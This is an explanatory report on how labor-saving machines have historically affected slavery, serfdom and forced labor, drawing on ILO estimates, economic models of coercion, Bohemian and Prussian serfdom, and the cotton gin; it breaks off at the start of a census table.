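# Labor-Saving Technology and Coerced Labor: The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI

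## Why employers coerce workers, and how a machine can change their reasons

Coerced labor is work that people accept, or cannot leave, because of force or the threat of force. Slavery and serfdom are its best-known forms, and they supplied a large part of the world's labor for most of recorded history. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle said that if shuttles wove by themselves and plectra played the lyre unaided, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He was explaining why slaves were necessary, but after the Industrial Revolution, when shuttles wove almost by themselves, people could read the passage as a forecast. Since then, some machines have displaced coerced workers, some have raised the demand for them, and employers bought some only after the coerced workers had left. A machine's effect on coercion depends a good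 deal on why the employer was using force.

### What counts as coerced labor

Under slavery, one person holds another as property and can usually sell them. Serfdom ties peasants to a lord's land and obliges them to give him labor or dues. In debt bondage, a worker has to work off a debt, which the lender can often inflate so that it is never paid off. Bonded labor includes debt bondage and also contracts that courts enforce by punishing workers who quit. States also coerce workers, for instance by making conscripts do civilian work or forcing political prisoners to labor. This report counts legal penalties as force, so a servant who faces jail for quitting is coerced even if nobody touches him.

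International law uses a similar test. The International Labour Organization's (ILO) Forced Labour Convention of 1930 covers work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" and that the worker has not volunteered for. The standard statistical source is *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the ILO, the human rights group Walk Free, and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). It counts a job as forced labor only if the worker has not given free and informed consent and has been coerced in some way. The coercion may come at recruitment, during the work, or when the worker tries to leave.

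Low pay alone does not make work coerced. A free worker may be very poor and have only one bad job to choose from, but can quit without being punished. According to Conning and Kevane's *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (2005), free people even in very poor societies can typically choose where to live, look for work with more than one employer, build up property, and borrow from whoever offers the best terms. Nor does decent pay show that a worker is free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) cites evidence from the slave South and from the ILO that coerced workers often receive close to what comparable free workers earn.

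A worker's consent at the start is also a poor guide to whether the labor is coerced. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, hundreds of thousands of poor Europeans paid for their passage to the Americas by signing contracts of indenture, often for five years, which the penal code helped enforce. Conning and Kevane think the bargain was reasonable for people who had no other way to finance the voyage, but it was still bonded labor once the ship had sailed.

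The latest global estimate is that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021, or 3.5 of every thousand people. Private parties held 17.3 million of them in work outside the sex trade, mostly in services, manufacturing, construction, farming and domestic work. Another 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and states forced 3.9 million to work. The more familiar figure of about 50 million people in "modern slavery" also counts 22 million people in forced marriages. *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby, 2026), written for a Catholic migration organization, still used that figure in August 2026.

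The estimate is based on household surveys in 68 countries between 2017 and 2021. Interviewers asked people whether they or anyone in their immediate family had worked against their will, and what had kept them from refusing. The answers covered 628,598 family members. For countries without a survey, statisticians imputed a rate from the country's region and its number of migrant workers. No survey covered North America, so they grouped it with Northern, Southern and Western Europe. The surveys included too few cases of sexual exploitation to use directly, so the statisticians extrapolated from case files on trafficking victims. For state-imposed labor, they relied on the ILO's supervisory findings and secondary sources.

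The 27.6 million figure is therefore a careful approximation that relies on a good deal of modeling. The previous estimate, for 2016, was 24.9 million, or 3.4 per thousand. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM regard the two totals as comparable and report an increase. But the method of filling in missing countries changed between the two rounds, and the rise from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand is small enough that it may reflect the new method as much as a real increase in forced labor.

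The surveys reveal more about how employers hold people. Among adults in forced labor outside the sex trade, 36 percent had wages withheld, which they would lose by leaving. About a fifth faced direct threats, 4 percent physical violence, and 2 percent confinement. Debt bondage accounted for a fifth of cases overall and 43 percent of those in mining. Another fifth of workers faced what the report calls abuse of vulnerability, typically a threat of dismissal against someone with no other livelihood. Many free workers fear dismissal for the same reason, so a stricter definition of forced labor would give a smaller number.

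### Domar's argument about free land

Forced labor is profitable for those who impose it. Just Style, a trade publication, reported an ILO estimate of close to $10,000 in profit per victim, up from an inflation-adjusted $8,269 in 2014. But free labor can be profitable too, and powerful landowners have at times hired people they could have enslaved. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969), published as a journal article in 1970, gives the best-known account of what determines this choice.

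Domar, an economist at MIT, began with Russia. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, the Muscovite state fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land because it was short of tax revenue. Land without peasants gave a soldier no income, and the peasants were leaving. Some went to better soil in the newly conquered Volga country, and others to the estates of great magnates who offered them privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted this stopped, and the government restricted the peasants' right to move, then eventually abolished it.

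When good land is so plentiful that anyone can start a farm, a worker will refuse any wage below what he could grow for himself. That is roughly everything he produces, so an employer who pays it has nothing left over. Giving all the land to a class of owners changes little as long as workers may move, because owners who are short of workers will bid wages back up. An owner can keep what the peasant produces above subsistence only if the state also takes away the peasant's right to move. Domar concluded that free land, free workers and an idle landowning class cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, but few large landlords. Muscovy had free land and landlords, and so it had serfs. Where land is scarce, landlords can live on rent and leave the workers free.

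Domar's argument does not predict which pair a society will end up with, because that depends on what the government does, which his model takes as given. He acknowledged that free land is neither sufficient nor necessary for serfdom. Without a government willing to bind the peasants, free land produces family farms, and serfdom can outlive the conditions that gave rise to it. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning later put the argument into a formal model in which production technology and the initial ownership of land also shape the outcome.

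The Black Death is the main difficulty for Domar's hypothesis. After 1348 the plague left much of Western Europe with far more land per worker, which by his logic should have brought serfdom back, but in England it did not return. Many historians have argued nearly the opposite, that scarcity freed the serfs because workers in short supply could find better terms elsewhere. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He guessed that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed free movement and those who had lost few would have opposed it. He also considered whether serfdom had not returned because landowners switched to sheep, which need much land and little labor, but he dropped the idea because English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

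Domar also explained why advancing technology need not end slavery, contrary to an older view that better-motivated free workers would pull further ahead of slaves until slavery died out. An owner compares a free worker's extra output with the extra cost. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a slave produces 70 and costs 20 to keep. The free worker adds 30 in output but 40 in cost, so the owner keeps the slave. If new technology raises the free worker's output to 130 and the free wage to 90, with nothing changed for the slave, the differences become 60 and 70, and the owner still keeps the slave. Progress raises the extra output but tends to raise the extra cost too, and which grows faster depends on the technology.

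### Effort, coercion and the outside option

Acemoglu and Wolitzky wanted a model in which labor scarcity could either increase or reduce coercion. Their model has one employer and one worker who are already matched. The employer may be a planter who has bought a slave, a lord with a serf born on his land, or a recruiter who has lured a migrant to a mine with false promises.

The employer moves first and chooses an amount of coercion, g (for "guns"), which includes guards, confiscated papers, courts that favor the employer and anything else that makes leaving worse. Each additional unit of coercion costs more than the last. The employer also sets the terms of the job, with a wage w if the work succeeds and a punishment p if it fails. The worker then accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets u − g, where u is the outside option, whatever the worker could get elsewhere through work, land,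 migration or public support. A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. Effort has a cost to the worker, c(a), that rises ever more steeply. Success brings the employer output worth V, and failure brings nothing.

Two conditions pin down the wage. The worker puts in effort up to the point where a little more costs as much as it gains. Success instead of failure means a wage instead of a punishment, so

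w + p = c′(a),

where c′(a) is the cost of a little extra effort. The terms must also be just good enough for the worker to accept them:

a·w − (1 − a)·p − c(a) = u − g.

Putting the first condition into the second gives the wage the employer has to pay for each success:

w = (1 − a)·c′(a) + c(a) + u − g.

The last two terms matter most to the argument. The wage rises by one unit for each unit increase in the value of the worker's outside option and falls by one for each unit of coercion. The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a, so one more unit of coercion saves an average of a. The employer therefore adds coercion until its marginal cost equals a.

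This is why effort and coercion reinforce each other. An employer who wants hard work has to pay the reward for success often, and so gains more from using coercion to reduce it. The smaller reward in turn makes each success cheaper, which gives the employer more reason to want hard work.

When V, the value of success, rises, the employer wants more effort, which makes coercion more profitable. When u, the value of the worker's alternatives, rises, each success costs the employer more in wages, so the employer settles for less effort, pays out less often and has less use for coercion. In the model, workers with good alternatives therefore benefit from both the alternatives and lighter coercion, although one might have expected employers to crack down on workers who could leave.

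In the 2021 estimates, about 14 of every thousand adult migrant workers were in forced labor outside the sex trade, compared with 4 of every thousand other adult workers. This gap is consistent with the idea that employers are more likely to coerce workers who have poor alternatives, as migrants without papers do. But employers can also threaten to report these migrants to the police, which makes them easier to coerce, and the survey figures can't separate the two explanations.

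More productive employers coerce more, so coerced workers are worse off under them, whereas free workers tend to do better at more productive firms. Coercion also lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, because it uses up resources to move income from one to the other. Its survival in an industry therefore doesn't show that it is efficient.

Two assumptions limit how widely the model applies. The first is that coercive employers do not compete with one another to attract workers, which fits serfs and captives better than laborers who can choose among several estates. The second is that the employer sees whether the work succeeded but cannot dictate effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would not depend on V or u.

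The model accounts for labor scarcity by placing many such pairs in one economy. With fewer workers, less output reaches the market and its price rises, which raises V. Fewer workers also mean higher wages in the free sector, which raises u. Domar described the first effect, and historians see the second after the Black Death. Having fewer workers increases coercion if it raises the value of output more than it raises outside options, and reduces coercion in the opposite case. Heavy coercion on one estate also worsens the alternatives of workers on all the others, because a runaway may end up with another coercive employer.

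The result could explain why coercion in western and eastern Europe diverged after the plague. On this reading, the plague mainly improved peasants' alternatives in the West, especially in towns. East of the Elbe, population decline coincided with strong Western demand for grain, and towns were few and weak. Serf labor therefore became more valuable while serfs' alternatives hardly improved, and serfdom grew harsher. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, although Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* did find that in Bohemia in 1757, coercion was greater where land was more plentiful relative to labor.

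### A worked example

Invented numbers show how a machine enters. Let effort cost a²/2 and coercion cost 5g²/2. An extra unit of coercion then costs 5g, and setting this equal to a gives g = a/5. The employer's profit is

a·(V − w) − 5g²/2, with w = a − a²/2 + u − g.

The most profitable effort satisfies V − u + g = 2a − 1.5a². Replacing g with a/5 leaves

V − u = 1.8a − 1.5a².

At the start, V = 0.34 and u = 0.04, so the left side of the equation is 0.30. Effort of 0.20 solves it, since 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30, and coercion g is 0.04. The employer makes a profit of 0.028, and the worker is left with u − g = 0.

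Now a machine takes over part of the job, and a worker's success is worth only 0.31. The left side falls to 0.27, effort to about 0.176 and coercion to about 0.035. The machine has made the worker less worth coercing, as Aristotle hoped machines would.

But if the machine also displaces free workers in the district, and the outside option falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the left side returns to 0.30 and coercion to 0.04. The employer then earns what he did before the machine arrived, while the worker's payoff has fallen from 0 to −0.03.

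In the last line of the table, the outside option stays at 0.04, but coercion becomes a fifth cheaper, for example because cameras replace some of the guards. Its cost is now 4g²/2.

| Situation | V | u | Effort a | Coercion g | Worker's welfare u − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| Machine lowers V | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.176 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
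| Machine lowers V and u | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.040 | −0.030 |
| Machine lowers V, coercion a fifth cheaper | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.183 | 0.046 | −0.006 |

The lower cost of coercion more than cancels the machine's effect, and the worker ends up under more coercion than at the start. The figures have no units and describe no actual estate. The simple effort cost also violates a condition that Acemoglu and Wolitzky impose to guarantee a single solution, but a direct check confirms that these are the employer's best choices. In real cases too, the amount of coercion depends on V − u and on the cost of coercion, so we can infer little from a machine's effect on V unless we also know how u and the cost of coercion change.

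### How technology reaches the coerced worker

A labor-saving technology is a machine or method that reduces the human work needed per unit of output in a given task. Its most obvious consequence is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers in the task the machine takes over. In the model, V falls for that task, and coercion falls with it. But this does not free a slave, because the owner can move him to other work or sell him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a market in slaves makes slaves worse off, because it moves them to more productive employers, who coerce more.

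The scale effect works against displacement. Cheaper production expands output, which requires more workers in the tasks that people still do. If a machine processes a crop that people must still pick by hand, picking becomes a complementary task, meaning that it gains value when a related task is mechanized. V rises for the pickers, so employers have more reason to coerce them. How far V rises depends on the market. A few growers selling to the whole world can expand without lowering the price much. When every producer adopts the machine, the price falls and reduces the gain, and the model's prediction about coercion is then ambiguous.

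The kind of work a machine leaves for people also matters. Coerced workers have good reason not to learn skills that make them more productive for their current employer, because he responds with more coercion. They even have reason to sabotage his equipment. They do benefit from skills they could use elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as one explanation of why coercion is common in work that requires mainly effort and rare in work that requires care. Conning and Kevane likewise note that landlords sometimes choose not to enslave peasants whose talents they need. A machine that leaves people only the heavy, simple part of a job may therefore encourage coercion more than one that leaves them the delicate part.

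Technology can also affect coercion by changing workers' outside options, even when it is used somewhere other than where they work. A factory in a town can raise what a runaway serf might earn, while a machine that puts free laborers out of work can lower it. Employers also change these options directly. Conning and Kevane describe landlords who rent plots only to tenants who also promise them labor. Each tenant may gain by signing, since the alternative is no land. But once most landlords insist on these terms, there is less competition for workers, and laborers as a class can end up poorer than if the law had banned the contracts.

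Technology also changes the cost of coercion, which is what an employer or state spends on guards, courts, surveillance and pursuit. A telegraph can lower that cost by carrying a runaway's description faster than the runaway travels, while a telephone can raise it by letting workers call for help. Surveillance can make guarding cheaper, and it may also let the employer watch effort itself and punish any slackening at once. The employer would then come close to dictating effort, and in the model, better outside options no longer reduce coercion when the employer can do that.

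The remaining channel is political power, the ability to shape laws and their enforcement, which determine who may be coerced and who pays for it. Few employers pay the full cost of coercion themselves, because publicly funded sheriffs, patrols and courts do much of the enforcement. A machine that enriches landowners may help them keep laws that allow coercion, and one that creates a rival group of employers who need mobile workers may help to undo those laws. Neither model explains these shifts. Domar took government as given, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave the politics of coercion to future work.

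Causation can also run from coercion to technology. Employers consider the relative costs of labor, land and machines when they choose machines. Force keeps labor cheap for the employer, which weakens the reason to buy a machine that saves labor. If the workers then leave, or the law frees them, the same machine may become worth its price. Where both free and coerced labor are possible, coercion can also affect which machine an employer chooses, because in the model employers favor investments that raise a worker's output by more than they raise the value of the worker's alternatives. So a region with many machines and few coerced workers may have adopted the machines first or lost the coerced workers first. To tell which change caused the other, a historian needs a case in which the machine arrived for reasons unrelated to the local labor system, or one in which the workers left for reasons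 unrelated to the machine.

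## Serfdom in Europe: manorial mills, Bohemian estates and Prussian industry

The water mill was one of the first machines to take over a large amount of heavy daily work. Without one, people, usually women or slaves, ground grain by hand between two stones. A hand mill yields a few kilograms of meal an hour, so a household of five that lived mostly on bread had to grind for an hour or more a day. A person turning a handle can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower. A modest water wheel delivers around two horsepower, so one mill, with a miller to tend it, could do the work of roughly twenty people.

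### Bloch and the lord's mill

The French historian Marc Bloch gave the best-known account of the water mill's spread in a 1935 essay. The Greeks and Romans had water mills by the first century BC, and the poet Antipater told the women who ground grain that they could now sleep late, because water nymphs would do their work. Yet Bloch thought the Romans built few mills because they had plenty of slaves to turn the stones. In his account, landowners had a reason to pay for mills when slaves became scarce in the late Empire, and mills then spread across Europe in the Middle Ages.

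Archaeologists have since undermined the dates by finding many Roman mills, including a complex of sixteen wheels at Barbegal in southern France, built in the second century AD, when slaves were still plentiful. So cheap slave labor did not stop the Romans from building mills, although it may have slowed them down. Historians still accept that mills became far more common in the Middle Ages, and they accept much of what Bloch wrote about who controlled them.

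A mill was expensive, and the lord usually paid for it. To secure his return, he could require his tenants to bring their grain to his mill and leave part of it as a toll, an obligation known in England as suit of mill. Some lords also banned hand mills. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' millstones and paved a floor with them. The townspeople broke up the floor in the revolt of 1381. Later work on English records has found that the monopoly was incomplete, since free tenants often escaped the obligation and many households went on grinding at home. In Prussia the monopoly lasted into the nineteenth century. *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) describes grain milling there as a noble privilege, with peasants legally bound to use their landlord's mill and lords investing some of the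 profits in new mills.

The mill saved peasants a great deal of work, and lords used their legal power to take part of the gain. But the mill did little to change the reasons for serfdom, because a serf who no longer had to grind grain still owed the lord days of work in the fields.

### Labor dues in Bohemia

The number of days of labor serfs owed varied widely, even between neighboring villages. The most detailed evidence on why comes from Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Klein and Ogilvie compared villages there under one legal system, whereas comparisons between countries, like those historians made for the Black Death, mix the effect of plentiful land with differences in laws and in the power of lords. Their 2017 paper covers 11,349 villages, and a 2021 version, written with Jeremy Edwards, adds a test of cause and effect.

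The data come from the Theresian Cadaster, a tax register of 1757. Each lord reported on his own villages. Village officials and managers from neighboring estates certified the reports, a state commission visited every village, and a central commission made corrections. A lord who exaggerated the labor he received risked higher taxes, and the village officials who checked his report had no reason to help him understate it.

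For each village, the register lists how many households owed labor, how many days they owed, and what animals they had to bring. Klein and Ogilvie made two measures from this. The first counts only human working days. By this measure, an average village of 13 or 14 households owed the lord 27 days a week, or about two days per household. The second also counts the work of draft animals, converted into human days, which raises the average to 321 days a week. About 16 percent of villages owed no labor, though their inhabitants were still serfs and could not freely move away.

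Plentiful land had the effect Domar predicted, but the effect was modest for human labor. In about three-quarters of villages, 10 percent more land per household went with 2 to 3.4 percent more human labor. When the measure included animals, the increase was 5 to 10 percent in more than nine-tenths of villages.

Klein and Ogilvie think it unlikely that harsh dues drove people away and so left more land for each remaining household, because serfs needed the lord's permission to leave and the law forbade them to divide or merge their holdings. But some unrecorded feature of a village could have influenced both its land per household and its dues. For the 2021 version, Klein and Ogilvie matched 5,199 villages to a register of 1654 and used land per household in that year to predict land per household in 1757. Since the Thirty Years War had emptied many farms, they counted abandoned holdings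 as well as occupied ones. The effect remained, and for most villages it was larger than in the simpler comparison.

This method works only if the unrecorded features began to influence dues after 1654. That is a strong assumption for Bohemia, because most villages were medieval and their founding charters set both the size of the holdings and the kinds of rent the serfs would pay. A lord who planned a village of large farms may have planned for labor dues at the same time.

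*Understanding the rise and fall of serf labour* (Klein 2018), a short summary for general readers, describes the relationship as an inverted U, in which dues rise with land per household and then fall where serfs are very scarce. The evidence for the fall comes from few villages. In the 2017 estimates, human labor dues stop rising at about 30 hectares per household, and only 1.3 percent of villages had more land than that. In the 2021 estimates, the peak comes at about 17 hectares, with fewer than 5 percent of the matched villages beyond it. Both versions fit a curve with a squared term, and when that term is negative, the curve must eventually turn down. For most of Bohemia, it is safer to say that dues rose with land per household and then leveled off.

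Klein and Ogilvie first explained the leveling off by physical limits. Where labor was very scarce, serf families needed nearly all of their own to survive, so lords could extract little more by force. In the later version they put more weight on supervision. A serf with a large farm lost more by working for the lord, so he had more reason to shirk, and the lord had to spend more on watching him.

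Land per household had an effect at least two and a half times as large on work with draft animals as on human work alone. One reason is that a lord could easily see whether an ox team had turned up. Serfs also had few other paying uses for a team, because towns wanted craftsmen more than haulage. Lords, meanwhile, needed teams to haul grain, wood and ore to the breweries, glassworks, ironworks and textile workshops that many of them had set up on their estates from about 1550. Part of the gap may also exist simply because only full peasant holdings, which were the larger farms, owed animal labor.

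Hauling for these manorial enterprises is an early case of a complementary task. Making glass or iron on the estate made hauling more valuable, and lords could compel serfs to do it. For work that needed more care or skill, lords used paid servants and laborers, many of whom were their own serfs.

Towns might have weakened the system by giving serfs somewhere better to work. To test this, Klein and Ogilvie calculated how much urban population lay near each village, giving closer towns more weight. Most kinds of town had no clear association with labor dues. But villages with more of the larger manorial towns nearby on other lords' estates owed more labor, probably because these towns gave lords a market for their goods. Klein and Ogilvie do not regard this as proof that towns caused heavier dues.

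Bohemian towns offered serfs little refuge. Only Prague, with about 60,000 people, and Cheb, with 7,000 or 8,000, had more than 5,000 inhabitants. Forty-three percent of serfs lived on estates with no town at all, and most towns belonged to a lord, who controlled movement there too. Townspeople also used their privileges to keep serfs out of crafts that competed with their own. Bohemia therefore provides little evidence of how strong, independent towns would have affected serfdom.

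### Industrial capital and emancipation in Prussia

Ashraf and colleagues studied what happened in Prussia when the lords themselves acquired a stake in industry. They argue that coercion works tolerably well in farming, where the work is simple, but badly in industrial tasks that require care. Fear makes people clumsy at delicate work, and an employer would need many skilled supervisors to check workers doing different tasks. An owner of industrial capital may therefore earn more from free workers, who have a reason to learn the job and do it well.

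In their model, output depends on capital K and effective labor H, which counts workers' care and skill as well as their numbers:

Y = A·H^(1−α)·K^α.

A is the level of technology, and α is the share of output that goes to capital owners when labor is free. Capital and effective labor make each other more productive. Serfs provide only basic labor, and the lord takes everything they produce beyond their subsistence. Free workers earn a competitive wage, so they make an extra effort when the wage is high enough. The lord then keeps only the share α, but of a larger output.

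The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Capital's share is one half, subsistence costs 40, and a free worker who exerts effort e supplies (1 + e)^0.8 units of effective labor. The lord owns more capital in each successive row.

| Output with serfs | Lord's income with serfs | Output with free workers | Lord's income with free workers | Payment lord needs to free them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
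| 100 | 60 | 110 | 55 | 5 |
| 150 | 110 | 216 | 108 | 2 |
| 200 | 160 | 349 | 175 | 0 |

A lord with little capital loses by freeing his serfs and wants compensation. One with more capital will accept less compensation, and one with a great deal will free them without any. If this is right, emancipation should have gone faster where lords owned more industrial capital, and serfs there should have paid less for it.

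However, the required gain is large. In the last row, free workers have to produce about 75 percent more than serfs for the lord to come out 15 ahead. The model produces gains of this size partly because it assumes that supervision cannot make serfs work more carefully.

Prussia allows a test because emancipation there was slow and uneven. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reforming officials gained the upper hand over the nobility. An edict of 1807 granted everyone personal freedom from 1810, but most peasants still owed labor. An ordinance of 1821 let those with hereditary rights to their land end these dues by paying the lord 25 times their annual value, in money or land. Either side could start the process, and an expert set the terms if they could not agree. Noble landowners dominated the assemblies that elected the local mediators, so a lord could do much to speed up or delay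 a settlement.

Ashraf and colleagues counted the settlements under this ordinance up to 1848 in 261 counties and divided them by the rural population of 1816, leaving out people on plots too small to qualify. The average rate was 6 percent and the highest 52 percent. These rates are not the share of serfs freed, because one settlement could free a whole household and nobody recorded how many serfs each county had at the start.

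They measure the lords' industrial capital by the number of water mills per 1,000 inhabitants in 1819. Lords owned nearly all of these mills, and counties with more of them later had more factories and steam engines. Windmills and horse mills predicted neither later industry nor faster emancipation. Water mills had given lords another way to charge their peasants, but here they are a proxy for the wealth that supposedly made lords willing to free the peasants.

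Counties with more mills freed their serfs faster. After controlling for climate, soil and other geography, one more mill per 1,000 people was associated with an emancipation rate about 2 percentage points higher, a substantial difference given the average rate of 6 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in mills was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in emancipation, or 0.21 with the full set of controls, which includes town size, schooling, railways and the amount of labor owed.

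Places with many mills may still have differed in some other way that affected emancipation. Ashraf and colleagues therefore used the slope of the land as an instrument, meaning something that affects how common mills were but should not affect emancipation in any other way. Water has too little force on flat land, and dams were hard to build on very steep land, so mills were most common on moderate slopes. Using only the variation in mills predicted by slope, they got an estimate of 0.24 with all controls, close to the original. But slope also affects how well land suits large grain estates and how easily goods reach a market. They controlled for soil, rainfall, waterways and roads, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

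The evidence is weakest within provinces. When Ashraf and colleagues compared counties only within each of Prussia's seven provinces, the estimate fell to 0.08 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They reply that this removes more than a fifth of the variation in mills, which are already a rough measure. The result also usually disappeared when they compared counties within arbitrary regions of similar size. That shows the result doesn't disappear because of something particular to the real provinces, but it also means the finding depends on differences between broad regions, which had different histories of lordship.

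The evidence on payments is stronger. Serfs paid less to end their dues where mills were common, even when areas within the same province are compared. If industry had mainly given serfs better jobs, they should have been willing to pay more for their freedom, which would have raised the price. The lower price suggests that lords were keener to settle. However, the historian Hartmut Harnisch has questioned the payment figures because officials published them soon after the revolution of 1848 and may have understated what peasants paid.

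One such lord was Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a tobacco manufacturer who bought three manorial estates in 1810 and 1811 and built up a porcelain factory, a machine works and a sugar refinery on them. According to his daughter, he soon insisted that his peasants be able to buy out their dues cheaply, and he campaigned for better practical teaching in rural schools.

### Reform, unrest and compensation

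Nathusius could make this choice because the state had already changed the law after a military defeat. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that the settlements they study depended on that reform. Their results explain why some lords settled sooner than others, not why Prussia abolished serfdom. An earlier draft, *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2017), called the decline of coercion "an inevitable by-product" of industry's growing need for skill. In the later version, Ashraf and colleagues say only that industrial capital partly drove it.

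They also compared their explanation with several others. Mills account for about 11 percent of the variation that their full model explains, and the size of the urban population, a proxy for serfs' outside options, accounts for about 10 percent. Population density accounts for 4 percent, and uprisings, French occupation and the purchase of noble estates by commoners each account for less than 1 percent.

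Fear of revolt may still have mattered, despite the result for uprisings. Peasant risings were almost absent in Prussia between 1811 and 1848, so comparing counties could reveal little about their effect. A threat that worried the government in Berlin would also have affected every county at once. The next major law, which let peasants on small plots buy out their dues, came in 1850, right after a revolution.

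Compensation is harder to dismiss. Sheilagh Ogilvie and A. W. Carus see Prussian emancipation as a transfer in which serfs gained and lords lost, and think lords accepted it because the state made sure they were compensated. Peasants with weaker rights to their land came under separate rules and had to give up between a third and two-thirds of their holdings as compensation. Many were left with too little to live on and kept working for the same estates as wage laborers. They could not easily leave, because until 1842 they needed a permit to move to another municipality, and even after that newcomers still had to pay a substantial admission fee.

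Ashraf and colleagues argue that these barriers help explain why lords agreed, since they could expect to keep their workers. But the barriers are hard to reconcile with the model, in which freed workers try harder because competition among employers guarantees them a good wage. An employer whose workers could hardly leave had less need to pay them for extra effort.

### Care, skill and the use of force

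Records from individual enterprises support the link between skill and free labor more directly than the county figures do. At the Wocklum ironworks in Westphalia, the records show serfs only carrying wood and ore. Experienced charcoal burners, whose work needed constant attention, earned high wages, and paid professionals delivered the finished iron. But the works also hired day laborers to wash and pound ore, routine work that serfs could presumably have done, so skill was not the only consideration.

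Bohemia differed mainly in who owned what and what work was left for serfs. In both countries, an ironworks or a glassworks needed some careful work and a lot of hauling. A lord whose income came largely from grain and carting had good reason to keep his serfs, and a new furnace could give them more carting to do. As more of his income depended on skilled workers, force became less useful to him. A technology that needs skill and initiative therefore gives employers a reason to reward the workers who use it, but not other workers. It may even make the people who fetch and carry for those skilled workers more profitable to coerce.

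Lords sometimes obtained skilled work without freeing their serfs. In the Silesian linen industry, they let serfs spin and weave at home for a piece wage, which gave them a reason to work well. The weavers remained serfs, and many had to buy their yarn from the estate and pay the lord a fee for permission to weave or cash in place of their field labor. But the economist Lujo Brentano observed in 1893 that free weavers had made the fine cloth and serfs the cheap cloth. Some historians partly blame serf labor for the industry's decline, because productivity was low and there was little incentive to adopt new methods.

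## The cotton gin and the growth of American slavery

Glassworks and ironworks on Bohemian estates gave serfs more hauling to do. The cotton gin is the most famous machine to have added to the work of coerced laborers, and its effect was far larger. Eli Whitney built his gin in Georgia in 1793 to separate cotton fiber from its seeds. In 1790 the United States had about 700,000 enslaved people and grew almost no cotton. By 1860 it had nearly four million enslaved people and supplied most of the cotton that British mills used. The gin made field labor more valuable, and popular histories often credit it with reviving slavery, but how much of slavery's growth it caused is much harder to determine.

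### What the gin mechanized

*Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode 2008) describes a working year that began in January, when enslaved workers cleared the old stalks and started plowing. They planted from April, then thinned the young plants and hoed out weeds. Picking ran from late August into December and took more labor than any other task on most plantations. Children and old people picked too, because the work required dexterity and stamina more than strength. In the early years, one person could plant and tend about twice as much cotton as they could pick, so the harvest limited how much a planter could grow.

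Picked cotton contained seeds, which outweighed the fiber by about three to one. Sea Island cotton, which grew only near the coast, had smooth seeds that a pair of rollers could squeeze out. Upland cotton grew across the interior, but its fuzzy seeds clung to the fiber. In Whitney's gin, wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the fiber through a metal grate too narrow for the seeds. Planting, hoeing and picking remained manual until slavery ended, and no practical mechanical picker came into use until the twentieth century.

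The traditional estimate is that a person could clean about a pound of upland fiber a day by hand. But *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* reports that most planters already used a foot gin, in which a pedal turned the rollers, and that one worker could clean about 25 pounds a day on it. The research group AI Impacts based the paper on old reports of cleaning rates, many of them from the historian Angela Lakwete. Whitney said that two people using his machine could clean 2,500 pounds a day. AI Impacts doubts this, because credible reports of improved versions a few years later stay below 400 pounds per person.

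A rough calculation shows how much the comparison matters. Around 1801, a worker picked about 28 pounds of seed cotton (cotton with the seeds still in it) a day. A quarter of that weight was fiber, so picking 100 pounds of fiber took about 14 days. The table adds the cleaning time, assuming an improved Whitney-type gin cleaned 300 pounds a day.

| Cleaning method | Days of picking | Days of cleaning | Total for 100 pounds of fiber |
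|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1 pound a day | 14.2 | 100 | 114.2 |
| Foot gin, 25 pounds a day | 14.2 | 4 | 18.2 |
| Improved Whitney-type gin, 300 pounds a day | 14.2 | 0.3 | 14.5 |

The new gin saved 87 percent of this labor compared with cleaning by hand, and about 20 percent compared with the foot gin. Both figures would be lower if the table included planting and hoeing.

AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin brought an immediate improvement that would have taken 10 to 25 years at the earlier rate of progress. The estimate relies mostly on secondhand claims, and it measures pounds of cotton per worker, which doesn't capture a gin's full value. Whitney's machine damaged the fiber, which textile makers disliked, and some growers kept their foot gins into the 1860s. But foot gins needed skilled operators, who were among the most valuable workers a planter had. Mechanics copied the new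 gin so quickly that almost every plantation in Mississippi had one by 1800.

The new gin made field workers more valuable to their owners by reducing the work of cleaning cotton. Cleaning one day's picking by hand took seven days of labor, so a planter gained little by sending more people into the fields. The gin reduced this to about a quarter of an hour, so almost everything a picker gathered could go to market at little extra cost.

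American growers sold to a huge and growing market, so they could greatly expand production without lowering the price much. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that cotton output grew by 6.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1860, while the real price fell by only 0.5 percent a year. The gin eliminated some cleaning jobs, but through this scale effect, growers needed far more people to plant, hoe and pick cotton.

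### Output, population and forced migration

The population figures below come from the federal census. The cotton figures are standard historical estimates, in bales of about 500 pounds.

| Year | Cotton output (thousands of bales) | Enslaved population (thousands) |
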